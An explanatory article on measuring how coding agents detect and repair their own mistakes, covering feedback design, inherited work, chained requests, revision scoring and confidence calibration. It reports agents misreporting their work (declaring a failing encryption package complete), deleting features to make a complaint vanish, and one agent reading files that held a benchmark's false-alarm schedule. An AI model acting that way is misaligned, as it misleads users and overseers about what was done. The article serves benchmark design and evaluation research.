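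Planted bugs make agents easier to compare. The altered programs that measure edge-case coverage can be reused here, as long as the designer commits the bug to the project's history. Otherwise the agent can find it with `git diff`, which lists uncommitted changes. But small edits mostly imitate a wrong calculation or condition. When Cuadron and Gupta had a model label 4,787 failed requests from BOBA-Bench, wrong logic accounted for only 11%. Agents more often broke behaviour that already worked (28%) or left part of the request undone (14%). A realistic set of planted bugs would include missing features as well as faulty ones.

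Unfinished work from another agent contains all of these mistakes without anyone having to invent them. Repairing that work doesn't strictly show that a model can correct its own errors, so a benchmark should report it separately from revisions of the agent's own attempts. But the task resembles a common situation in which a user starts a new session and asks an agent to continue code from an earlier one.

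### How much to tell the agent

Feedback ranges from nothing at all to a full account of what went wrong. The username bug from Django shows the difference:

| Feedback | What the agent learns | Who might supply it in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nobody, if the user trusts the agent's report |
| "Verification failed" | The patch is wrong | A user who tries the feature and rejects it without explanation |
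| Failing test named | The test of ASCII usernames fails | An automated check that reports only test names |
| Full output | The validator accepted "trailingnewline" followed by a newline | An automated check in a project that already has the right test |

A self-correction test should give an agent only the feedback it would have in real use. In most projects, that rules out the results of the hidden tests, because the developers wrote those tests along with the fix. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls an experiment unrealistic if the model receives information that a deployed system couldn't get, such as the correct answer. Experiments with more feedback can still be useful, but the designer should report their results separately.

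Earlier researchers had distinguished between correction with and without outside feedback, and Huang and colleagues measured how much the difference matters. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer questions, review their answers and try again, for up to two rounds. In one version, they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. In the other, which they called intrinsic self-correction, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

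| Model and questions | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised without it, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key identified the model's wrong answers, which on multiple-choice questions also eliminated an option. It also limited revision to those answers, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. Without the key, revision made every score worse.

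Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks just by criticising their own answers. Correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code. They concluded that producing good feedback was the bottleneck.

These models are several generations old, and Huang and colleagues tested them on reasoning questions instead of code, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The distinction is also less sharp for a coding agent, which can gather evidence by running programs and writing tests even when the benchmark gives it no feedback.

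The content of the feedback can matter more than the number of attempts. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, gave Gemini 3 Flash 30 descriptions of text patterns like the one in Django's username check. The model had to write each pattern, with up to four attempts:

- With no revision, it solved 5 of the 30 tasks (17%).
- When the researchers asked it to correct itself without any specifics, it solved 8 (27%).
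- When they told it only how many checks had failed, it solved 7 (23%).
- When they showed it up to four example strings that its pattern had wrongly accepted or rejected, it solved 27 (90%).

The example strings came from the hidden checks, so the model could tailor its pattern to them. In a longer run, it passed the hidden checks on all 30 tasks, but further probing found errors in seven of the patterns. A coding benchmark that reveals the output of its hidden tests needs a second set of tests, kept secret from the agent, to score the revision.

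Extra attempts can also raise a score without self-correction. Huang and colleagues compared a debate among copies of a model with a majority vote over the same number of answers. With nine answers each, the debate scored 83.0% on the mathematics questions and the vote scored 88.2%. To isolate the effect of feedback, a designer should give a comparison group the same extra budget without feedback.

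### Inherited work that looks finished

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice errors in work that another agent had submitted as complete. They had three models, from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families, attempt tasks from DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, with up to eight hours per run. They kept a result only if the model had declared the task done and the hidden tests failed. Two reviewers confirmed that each was a coherent attempt and that the tests matched the request. This produced 198 starting points, of which 165 were code repositories from 90 DeepSWE tasks and 33 were machines from 21 Terminal-Bench tasks, including their installed software and running programs.

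The median repository passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, and just over half of the repositories had only one to three tests still failing.

Five other agents received the original request and the inherited files, with no indication that anyone had attempted the task before. On the repository tasks, the earlier changes appeared as uncommitted edits, which the agents could discard to start again. For comparison, each agent also attempted the same tasks from the original starting point.

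| Agent | Repository tasks, clean start | Repository tasks, inherited start | Terminal tasks, clean start | Terminal tasks, inherited start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 12.7% |

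Starting from nearly finished work instead of a clean start lowered the agents' success rates by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on the repository tasks and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on the terminal tasks. The terminal figures are rough because there were only 21 tasks, so each counts for almost five points. The agents' ranking also changed. Qwen 3.8 Flash came last on the repository tasks from a clean start but second from nearly finished work, so an ordinary pass rate would have been a poor guide to which agent to trust with taking over existing work.

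In 58.9 to 88.2% of the failed repository runs, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. From a clean start, the same agents passed 72.8 to 88.4% of the tests that the inherited code failed, so most of these tests were within their ability.

Li and colleagues call this pattern acceptance bias, in which the agent takes the existing work as the definition of what remains to be done and stops comparing that work with the request. Every agent looked at the inherited changes, but none threw them away. The failed runs kept 86.4 to 98.6% of the lines that the earlier agent had written. The clearest sign is that agents rarely edited the files that the reference solution changes but the earlier agent had left alone. They edited at least one of these files in only 6.7 to 15.0% of runs from an inherited start, compared with 40.5 to 47.9% of runs from a clean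 start. They often opened the files without changing them.

In one task, the agent had to build an encryption package, and the inherited code failed 11 hidden tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash had passed all 11 from a clean start. Starting from the inherited code, it inspected the changes, ran the package's visible tests, which passed, and submitted without editing any files. Its closing message was "I have implemented the requested encryption package."

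An agent might have a good reason to leave uncommitted changes alone, since they could be the user's deliberate work. That would justify caution about rewriting them, but not reporting that the whole request is complete. It's unclear how well the results carry over to the strongest agents, because the five agents included neither a Claude model nor OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Sol already behaved somewhat differently from the others. In 11 of 30 failed runs that the researchers sampled, it identified a defect in the inherited work and tried to repair it, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash each did so in at most two.

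### Twenty requests in a row

In BOBA-Bench, agents have to work with any mistakes they made earlier. Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models on 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request opens a new conversation, in which the agent sees the code left by the previous request but doesn't remember writing it. Hidden tests run after every request, but the agent never learns the results, and the next request arrives even if the last one failed. An agent completes a chain if the final code passes all the hidden tests.

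The models completed 51% of chains on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. They succeeded on about 95% of requests taken one at a time.

Much of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. An agent with an independent 95% chance of getting each request right would get through 20 of them without an error only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The actual share of flawless chains was just under 40%. A low completion rate therefore doesn't show that early mistakes cause later ones.

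A separate experiment with three of the models provides better evidence. Cuadron and Gupta made the same request straight after one of the model's undetected mistakes and on the developers' own correct code, then compared the results.

| Model | Failed after an undetected mistake | Failed on the developers' code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
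| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

These figures count only failures of the new request's tests, so the old mistake doesn't automatically count against the agent twice. Agent-written code that had passed its tests was nearly as good a foundation as human code. Success rates on the next request differed by less than four points for every model.

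A chain can also produce errors that a single task can't. In 44% of chains that went wrong, the first failure involved breaking something that had worked, usually a feature from an earlier request. One chain is based on Cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was for three decorators, labels that a programmer puts above a function to register it as a command. GPT-5.6 Sol built them correctly. Request 9 was to make them work in combination. The agent checked the history, saw that the latest commit had added the decorators, and decided there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. It redesigned them, and two no longer worked when used alone. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed for the rest of the chain.

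Agents rarely found such errors later. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again. As in FeatureArc, the agents' own testing helped little. They ran tests before 97% of submissions, but 8.3% of the submissions that followed a passing run failed, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

### What one message can repair

Cuadron and Gupta then repeated the chains with minimal feedback. If any hidden test failed after the agent worked on a request, they gave it one repair round before the next request. They repeated the latest request in a new conversation and told the agent that external verification had failed, but not how.

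Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for seven of the ten models it was larger than chance would plausibly produce. The repair rounds also raised the average share of chains in which an agent broke a passing test at some point, from about 35% to 41%. The agent had to repair code it no longer remembered writing, and every extra round of editing was another chance to break something.

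The experiments give several different repair rates, which aren't interchangeable:

| Setting | What the rate counts | No message | "Verification failed", one round | Failing tests named, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation each time, ten models | Newly failing tests that pass after the next request | 8–30% | 28–60% | Not measured |
| New conversation each time, isolated repair rounds | Mistakes repaired | Not measured | Claude Opus 5.5: 16.8%; GPT-6.1 Sol: 12.6% | Claude Opus 5.5: 44.5%; GPT-6.1 Sol: 37.1% |
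| One continuous conversation, five models | Mistakes repaired | Not measured | 29.4–45.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 46.4%; Kimi K3: 46.8% |

With the bare message, Claude Opus 5.5's repair rate is 60% in the first row and 16.8% in the second. The first figure counts only individual tests that had just begun to fail. The second counts whole mistakes, and its starting points include old errors that had survived earlier repair rounds. The new conversation also quotes only the latest request, even if the failing test belongs to an earlier one, so the agent may look in the wrong place. A benchmark that reports a repair rate should state what counts as one error, how old the errors are and whether the agent still has the conversation in which it made them.

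Telling the agent which tests failed worked much better than repeatedly telling it only that something was wrong. In new conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 44.5% after one round with the failing tests named, but only 28.8% after four rounds without them. In a continuous conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol needed about four rounds without the test names to match one round with them. After eight such rounds, it had repaired only 53.9% of its mistakes.

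Some of the remaining errors may be due to the tests rather than the agents. When a model re-examined the failures that looked suspicious, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests (17%) to tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it. An agent can't deduce an unstated requirement from the words "verification failed", but it may be able to deduce it from the name of a test. Some of the benefit of naming tests could therefore come from revealing requirements that the request left out.

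### When the feedback is wrong

If a benchmark sends the message only when work is wrong, the agent can safely change its work whenever it receives one. Real users sometimes reject correct work. Cuadron and Gupta simulated this on 100 chains by also sending the message as a false alarm after a random share of correct submissions, in a continuous conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra resubmitted their work unchanged after only 1.4% and 0.7% of false alarms, respectively. Most of their needless edits did no harm, and they broke correct code after fewer than 2% of false alarms.

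The damage from false alarms adds up over a long chain. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 44 of 100 chains when it received no messages, 60 when it received accurate ones, and 47 when half of its correct submissions also received a false alarm. False alarms were more harmful in new conversations. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions there led five models to break a passing test between 3.5 and 11.4% of the time.

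In the first version of this experiment, the software stored the schedule of false alarms in a folder that the agents could read, and GPT-5.6 Sol opened at least one of the files in 13% to 19% of runs. It resubmitted unchanged work after 11.3% of false alarms in that version, compared with 1.4% once Cuadron and Gupta sealed the folder. Benchmark designers who give agents feedback need to hide the feedback system as carefully as they hide the tests.

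### Failing to notice and failing to fix

An agent may leave an error in place because it didn't notice the error, or because it noticed but couldn't repair it. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) measured detection and repair separately on the same failures. Agents wrote programs to play games, manage a simulated online service and compile reports from several apps. The programs then ran without the agent. Some instructions also asked the agent to include checks on the program's assumptions, so that the program could raise an alarm if one stopped being true.

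The researchers then planted faults by changing the environment and leaving the program alone. In Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers, one program checked that the number of divers on board rose by one each time the submarine reached a diver. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached another one, so the check never ran and the program reported no error even though it rescued nobody.

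A program counted as failing if it lost more than half its original performance. Codex's checks missed 52% of failures in Seaquest, 55% in a second game, 64% in the online service and 89% in the report task, but caught all eight in a third game. For each failure, whether or not an alarm had sounded, the researchers gave the agent a session to repair its program, without telling it what had changed. In Seaquest, the online service and the report task, Codex repaired 161 of the 169 failures that had raised no alarm, including some in programs that had no checks.

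So Codex could usually fix what its checks had missed, and it could also write better checks. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph to the instructions explaining that only a failed check would call the agent back. With that paragraph, Codex's new programs missed 6% of failures in Seaquest, down from 69%, and none in the report task, down from 95%. Three open models still missed 84% or more in the report task. Weaker models can also struggle with repair. Mistral Medium 3.5 and Gemma 4 usually failed to repair the online service even when the researchers called them.

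Coding agents in repositories seem to struggle both to notice errors and to fix them. Their unprompted repair rates are low, which suggests that they miss many errors, but in BOBA-Bench they also left more than half of their mistakes in place after being told that something was wrong. Repairs may be harder in repositories because a patch that fails one hidden test can look correct, whereas an agent can see the problem as soon as it runs a game program that has lost half its score.

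A designer can separate the steps by giving an agent the same faulty repositories at three levels of feedback. Suppose it repairs 20 out of 100 with no feedback, 35 when told that verification failed, and 55 when also given the name of the failing test. Then there were roughly 15 errors it could repair but had not noticed. It could repair another 20 only with help finding them, and could not repair the remaining 45 even with that help. Results vary from run to run, so each condition needs several runs with the same budget. The instructions should also stay the same apart from the feedback, since one paragraph made such a difference to Codex. Some repositories should contain correct work, because otherwise an agent could do well by assuming that everything it inherits is broken.

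## Scoring revisions: what was fixed and what was broken

To score a revision, a benchmark runs the hidden tests on the agent's work twice, once before the revision and once after it. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks, gets 120 right, and then reviews and revises all 200 patches:

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 108 | 12 | 120 |
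| **Wrong at first** | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| **Total** | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The revision changes the outcome of 28 tasks, but the pass rate rises only from 60% to 62% because it fixes 16 and breaks 12. The successful correction rate is the share of wrong work that the revision makes right, here 16 of 80 (20%). The false reversal rate is the share of right work that it makes wrong, here 12 of 120 (10%).

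A designer needs the results of individual tasks to calculate these rates, because the totals don't determine them. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) re-examined Huang and colleagues' experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to school mathematics questions. GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right at first and 183 after one round of review. It may have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or fixed all nine and broken 17, so its successful correction rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

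A large overall gain in accuracy can hide many correct answers that became wrong during revision. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models revise their answers to reading, mathematics and causal reasoning questions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the mathematics questions rose by 25.5 percentage points, but the model also changed 44 of its 230 correct answers (19.1%) to wrong ones.

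Both rates depend on the setup as well as the model. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 short programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it worked from the program alone, and 100 when the prompt also included material from another model. This is another reason to publish the agent's exact instructions and all other input it receives during the revision.

### Combining the two rates

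An agent can avoid false reversals by never changing anything, so neither rate means much without the other. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, combines them in two ways. If s is the successful correction rate and f the false reversal rate, then:

balanced accuracy = ((1 − f) + s) / 2

In the example, the score is (90% + 20%) / 2, or 55%. An agent that never revises its work scores 50%, as does one that breaks everything it got right and fixes everything it got wrong.

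Balanced accuracy treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. A cost-weighted loss lets the designer choose how bad each one is:

loss = (cost of breaking × f + cost of missing × (1 − s)) / 2

A lower loss is better. If both penalties are 1, the example agent's loss is 0.45, compared with 0.50 for an agent that never revises. If the penalty for breaking working code is three times the penalty for leaving an error in place, the loss rises to 0.55, and the agent would do better not to revise. Designers should choose the penalties before they see any results, since a different choice can change which agent scores best.

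Both formulas give right and wrong work equal weight, regardless of how much there is of each. This helps when comparing agents with different first-attempt pass rates, but it doesn't measure whether revision is worthwhile on a particular set of tasks. To measure that, Zhang proposes taking the number of corrections and subtracting both the false reversals, weighted by their relative harm, and the cost of the extra computation. With false reversals weighted threefold, the example gives 16 − 3 × 12 = −20 before subtracting the cost of computation.

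### When revision starts to do harm

Suppose the agent gets 180 of the 200 tasks right at first and revises with the same two rates:

| | 120 right at first | 180 right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong work fixed (20%) | 16 | 4 |
| Right work broken (10%) | 12 | 18 |
| Net change | +4 | −14 |
| Right after revision | 124 | 166 |

The agent is no worse at revising, since its balanced accuracy is still 55%. More of its work is already correct before it revises, so it has fewer errors to fix and more chances to break something that was right.

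If p is the share of tasks that are right at first, the revision fixes (1 − p) × s of all tasks and breaks p × f of them. The pass rate rises only if the first amount is larger:

(1 − p) × s > p × f

Rearranging this gives the break-even condition:

p < s / (s + f)

In the example, the limit is 20 / (20 + 10), or about 67%. Revision helps an agent that starts at 60% and harms one that starts at 90%.

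This requirement is harder to meet for strong agents. Reitich calculates that an agent's successful correction rate must be more than three times its false reversal rate if it starts at 75%, and more than 19 times if it starts at 95%. The agents in BOBA-Bench got about 95% of single requests right. At that level, a revision step that breaks more than about 5% of right work lowers the pass rate even if it fixes every error. In 2023, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* described a similar problem with correcting language models' reasoning mistakes. The same correction method that would raise a score of 50% to 68.6% would lower a score of 99% to 92.8%.

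Repeating the revision doesn't remove the limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the two rates stay constant, the pass rate moves towards s / (s + f) wherever it starts. The agent that began at 60% would rise towards 67%, and the one that began at 90% would fall towards it.

In practice, the rates at which an agent fixes and breaks programs change from round to round. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had a small open model revise 30 faulty Python functions three times each, in five separate runs, with up-to-date test output. The share of correct programs fell from 82.0% after the first revision to 67.3% after the second, while the share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7%. These figures imply that the second revision fixed 4 of 27 wrong programs and broke 26 of 123 correct ones. A benchmark that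 gives credit if any version passes would record this loss as progress, so benchmarks should score the version the agent finally submits.

Gao and colleagues forced the model to continue, whereas a working agent can stop. They also tried a safeguard that rejected any revision that failed an extra set of tests. It reduced false reversals from 13 of 135 right programs to none, but it also reduced successful corrections from 100 of 135 wrong programs to 93.

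### Revising or starting again

A revision uses computation that could have gone to a fresh attempt. Suppose the agent learns which 80 patches failed and fixes 16 of them. If fresh attempts using the same amount of computation would have solved 24, revision was the worse choice. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) made this comparison with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that repair often did no better than fresh attempts, especially when computation was limited.

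*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) gave small open models up to eight retries on 378 short Python tasks. In one condition the model saw its failed program and the test output, and in another it saw only the original request.

| Model size (parameters) | No retry | Repair with test output | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 73.5% | 77.8% |
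| 7 billion | 70.9% | 81.0% | 82.0% |

For the smallest model, repair seems to add 12.2 points compared with no retry, but it scores 6.1 points lower than fresh attempts. Verma attributes the lower score to anchoring, because models that saw their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33 to 68% of retries, compared with 2 to 14% for fresh attempts. The score difference at 7 billion parameters is small enough to be chance.

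Other experiments favour repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repair with fresh attempts on short programming exercises, using four models. Repair used 11 to 54% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) and matched or beat fresh attempts for every model except the smallest. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), guided repair recovered 85.3% of 252 failures within five retries, compared with 68.3% for fresh attempts. However, a fixed template recovered 86.1%, so the advantage didn't seem to depend on matching the advice to the error.

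A middle course is to keep the agent's investigation and discard its edits. *PAUSE* (2026) tried this on 223 failed repository tasks. Resuming from just before the first edit, with a new plan, recovered 79 tasks. Restarting from scratch with the same plan recovered 81 but took twice as many model calls and 22% more tokens. These tasks are closer to real coding work than Verma's short exercises, and the results suggest that an agent's reading of the code can be worth keeping even when its patch fails.

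Designers may have to build the fresh-attempt condition themselves. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of coding agents and found that six of the nine driven by a language model only refine a single attempt.

Benchmark designers also have to decide how the agent chooses between attempts. Verma's retries stopped as soon as a program passed the tests, so no choice was needed. Without those test results, replacing every first patch with a fresh one would leave the expected pass rate at 60%, because the second attempt is no better than the first on average. In a fair comparison, the agent chooses whether to submit its first patch or a fresh one, and its choice is scored in the same before-and-after table. The fresh attempt and the choice together should use no more tokens or money than the revision, because one revision of a long session can use far more than one short attempt.

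### Code that needed no revision

FixedBench (Gloaguen and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark of 200 tasks that have already been fixed. Five models tested on it made needless changes in 35 to 65% of cases. A memorised fix helps little because the fix is already in place. Agents may add tests or edit comments without penalty.

Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two of the models. They also gave the agents 150 half-fixed tasks, in which the code already contained a weaker model's failed patch.

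| Code and instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left it alone | GPT-5.4 mini left it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code, bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Fixed code, told to edit | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Fixed code, told to reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Fixed code, told to reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no changes | 80.5% | 88.5% |
| Half-fixed code, bug report only | 70.7% | 77.3% |
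| Half-fixed code, told to reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no changes | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Permission to make no changes made Sonnet more likely to leave already-fixed code alone. When it was told only to reproduce and fix the bug, it recognised in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already gone, but left the code alone in only 65.5%. With permission to make no changes, it recognised this about as often (81.0%) and left the code alone in 80.5%.

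The same permission made both agents more passive on half-fixed code. Their success rates there, already low, fell from 8.7% to 6.0% for Sonnet and from 5.3% to 2.9% for GPT-5.4 mini. These drops are within the margin of error, but the agents clearly hadn't become better at telling finished code from unfinished code. With only the bug report, Sonnet edited 35.0% of the fixed tasks and 29.3% of the half-fixed ones, so it was slightly more likely to edit code that didn't need it. This comparison is rough because the two sets contain different tasks. A benchmark with only fixed code would have rewarded the permission without detecting that it made the agents more passive on half-fixed code.

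Benchmarks should report needless edits separately from false reversals, and run the hidden tests to find out how many of the edits broke something.

### Criticism that is wrong

Agents also break correct work when a user wrongly objects to it. In Bui's method, Thinking-in-Bets (October 2026), before reading the user's message, the agent privately lists the main claims about its work, the checks that support each claim, and its confidence in each. If the user then makes a vague complaint about a well-supported claim, the agent keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent checks it and changes the code only if it finds an error.

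Bui first tested this in patch review. The agent judged whether a finished patch met each of its requirements, then received a complaint that named no failing case. On one of the two benchmarks, Gemini 4.0 Argon changed its verdict on 37 of 416 satisfied requirements (8.89%) without the list and on none of 433 with it. Across five Gemini models and both benchmarks, the rate of false reversals fell from 12.2% to 0.02% with the list. Only the verdicts changed in these tests, not the code, and an agent that ignored every complaint would also have had a false reversal rate of zero.

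A second, more demanding experiment used four of the models. The agent submitted a patch, a reviewer complained about one requirement, and hidden tests determined whether the complaint was justified. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the list cut false reversals after mistaken complaints from 16.7% to zero, but it also made the agent less responsive to real bugs. The agent made no edit after 10 of 26 valid complaints with the list, compared with 4 of 24 without it. The share of valid complaints that led to no edit rose for all four models, although the final pass rate improved for three.

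The timing of the list matters. In a test with finished reports instead of code, agents received mistaken criticism of 75 good drafts and valid criticism of 25 flawed ones:

| When the agent wrote its list | Good drafts broken | Flawed drafts fixed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 71% |
| After reading the criticism | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 75% |
| Before reading the criticism | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 90% |

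Writing the list too early can also do harm. Writing a list every turn lowered the task pass rate of all four models tested when the code was unfinished and users mixed valid and mistaken complaints. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. Bui suggests that the list can commit an agent to an incomplete draft.

Bui works at Google and tested only Gemini models, with simulated users whose mistaken complaints were usually brief. Results might differ for other models, or for users who argue at length for a wrong conclusion.

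### Repairs that remove the feature

An agent can also make a complaint go away by deleting the code that caused it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often this happens. Wynter planted violations of project rules in 25 pull requests, each of which added a small feature to an open-source project. In one, a database module imported code from the web interface. Three Claude models each reviewed and repaired every pull request five times, for 125 runs per model.

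| Model | Violation gone | Violation gone, feature kept | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 28% | 13 of 125 runs |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72% | 47% | 31 of 125 runs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 80% | 45% | 44 of 125 runs |

Fable, the largest model, would rank first on a benchmark that checked only whether the violation was gone, but Sonnet is slightly ahead when only repairs that kept the feature are counted. Fable also deleted the feature in 5 of 25 runs on pull requests that contained no violation, and made needless code edits in the other 20. The instruction to fix any problems may have encouraged this by implying that there were some.

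Wynter then gave the agents findings from an external checker that located each violation and warned them if they deleted a new file. Fable removed no features with this help, and 93% of its runs produced a repair that compiled and kept the feature. With the deletion warning off, it removed the feature in 17 runs, and Sonnet did so in 29, almost as often as without the checker. Wynter's company sells the checker, and the same team built the scorer, so the size of the improvement needs independent confirmation. The reported deletions by agents working alone are easier to trust, because anyone can check whether a file is missing from the final code.

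Looking for missing files would not catch 21 Python repairs in which the agent kept the file but removed the behaviour that the pull request had added, such as a check on user input. Hidden tests of the feature would catch these removals. Where none exist, a person can compare the functions present before and after the revision, and the benchmark can report removals as a separate outcome instead of counting them as successful corrections.

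## Scoring stated confidence

An agent that can't repair a mistake can still warn the user about it. A stated probability of success is more useful than a plain warning because it lets users choose how much risk to accept. To score these probabilities, a benchmark records the agent's confidence in each patch before running the hidden tests, then compares it with the test results.

In *Quality and Trust in LLM-generated Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of scoring, long used in weather forecasting, to code generation. They measured three models' confidence when writing functions, completing lines and repairing bugs, and found it poorly calibrated in most cases.

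Suppose agent A attempts 100 tasks:

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 33 | 27 | 55% |
| 50% | 40 | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| **All (average 74%)** | **100** | **45** | **55** | **45%** |

Agent A is overconfident, but its stated confidence is somewhat informative, because it passes more often when it reports 90%. Agent B also passes 45 of the 100 tasks, but reports 45% confidence every time.

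### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated probabilities are from observed pass rates. The designer groups tasks with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and pass rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

N is the total number of tasks. Group k has nₖ tasks, a pass rate of aₖ and an average stated confidence of cₖ. For agent A:

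ECE = 0.6 × |0.55 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.30 − 0.50| = 0.29

Agent A's confidence is therefore off by 29 percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident, so *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) also reports average confidence minus the pass rate. For agent A, that is 0.74 − 0.45, or +0.29. This equals the ECE because the agent is overconfident in both groups.

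Agent B has an ECE of zero. Any agent that knows roughly how often it passes can get close to zero by always stating that rate as its confidence. Using the test results is even easier. In one comparison, Siddiq and colleagues generated 20 programs per task and set the confidence in each program to the share of the 20 that passed. ECE was close to zero, but all 20 programs for a task had the same confidence, so it couldn't be used to tell the good programs from the bad.

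### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and result:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated confidence on task i, and yᵢ is 1 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a pass adds 0.01 to the sum and a failure adds 0.81. At 50%, either result adds 0.25. Agent A scores (33 × 0.01 + 27 × 0.81 + 40 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.322.

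The Brier score measures how accurate the probabilities are overall, which depends on both calibration and discrimination. To see the two separately, a designer can group the tasks by stated confidence and split the score into three parts, where a is the overall pass rate:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

| Part | Formula | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Σ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − cₖ)² | 0.0895 | 0 |
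| Resolution | Σ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − a)² | 0.0150 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | a × (1 − a) | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| **Brier score** | | **0.3220** | **0.2475** |

Reliability is a squared version of calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is higher when pass rates differ more between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on the overall pass rate. The split into these three terms is exact only if every task in a group has the same stated confidence.

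Agent B gets the better score even though it gives every patch the same confidence. Agent A distinguishes between patches, but its overconfidence worsens its score about six times as much as its resolution improves it.

The expected Brier score is lowest, and therefore best, when the stated probability equals the true one, so an agent can't gain by misstating its confidence. But it can get a perfect score on a task by submitting an empty patch and stating 0%. The score also depends on the pass rate. An agent that passes 95 of 100 tasks and states 95% on every one scores 0.0475, even though its stated confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it passes from the ones it fails.

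To adjust for the pass rate, Spiess and colleagues report a skill score, which compares the Brier score with that of an agent that always states the overall pass rate:

skill = 1 − Brier / (a × (1 − a))

Agent B's skill is zero and agent A's is −0.30. Small positive values can still be useful. According to Spiess and colleagues, the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

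### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Agent A has 45 passing and 55 failing patches, which make 2,475 pairs of one passing and one failing patch. It orders 33 × 28 = 924 pairs correctly and 12 × 27 = 324 wrongly, and the other 1,227 are ties. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (924 + 613.5) / 2,475, or about 0.62. A perfect ranking scores 1. Agent B ties every pair, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

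AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots the share of passing patches accepted against the share of failing patches accepted as the confidence threshold falls.

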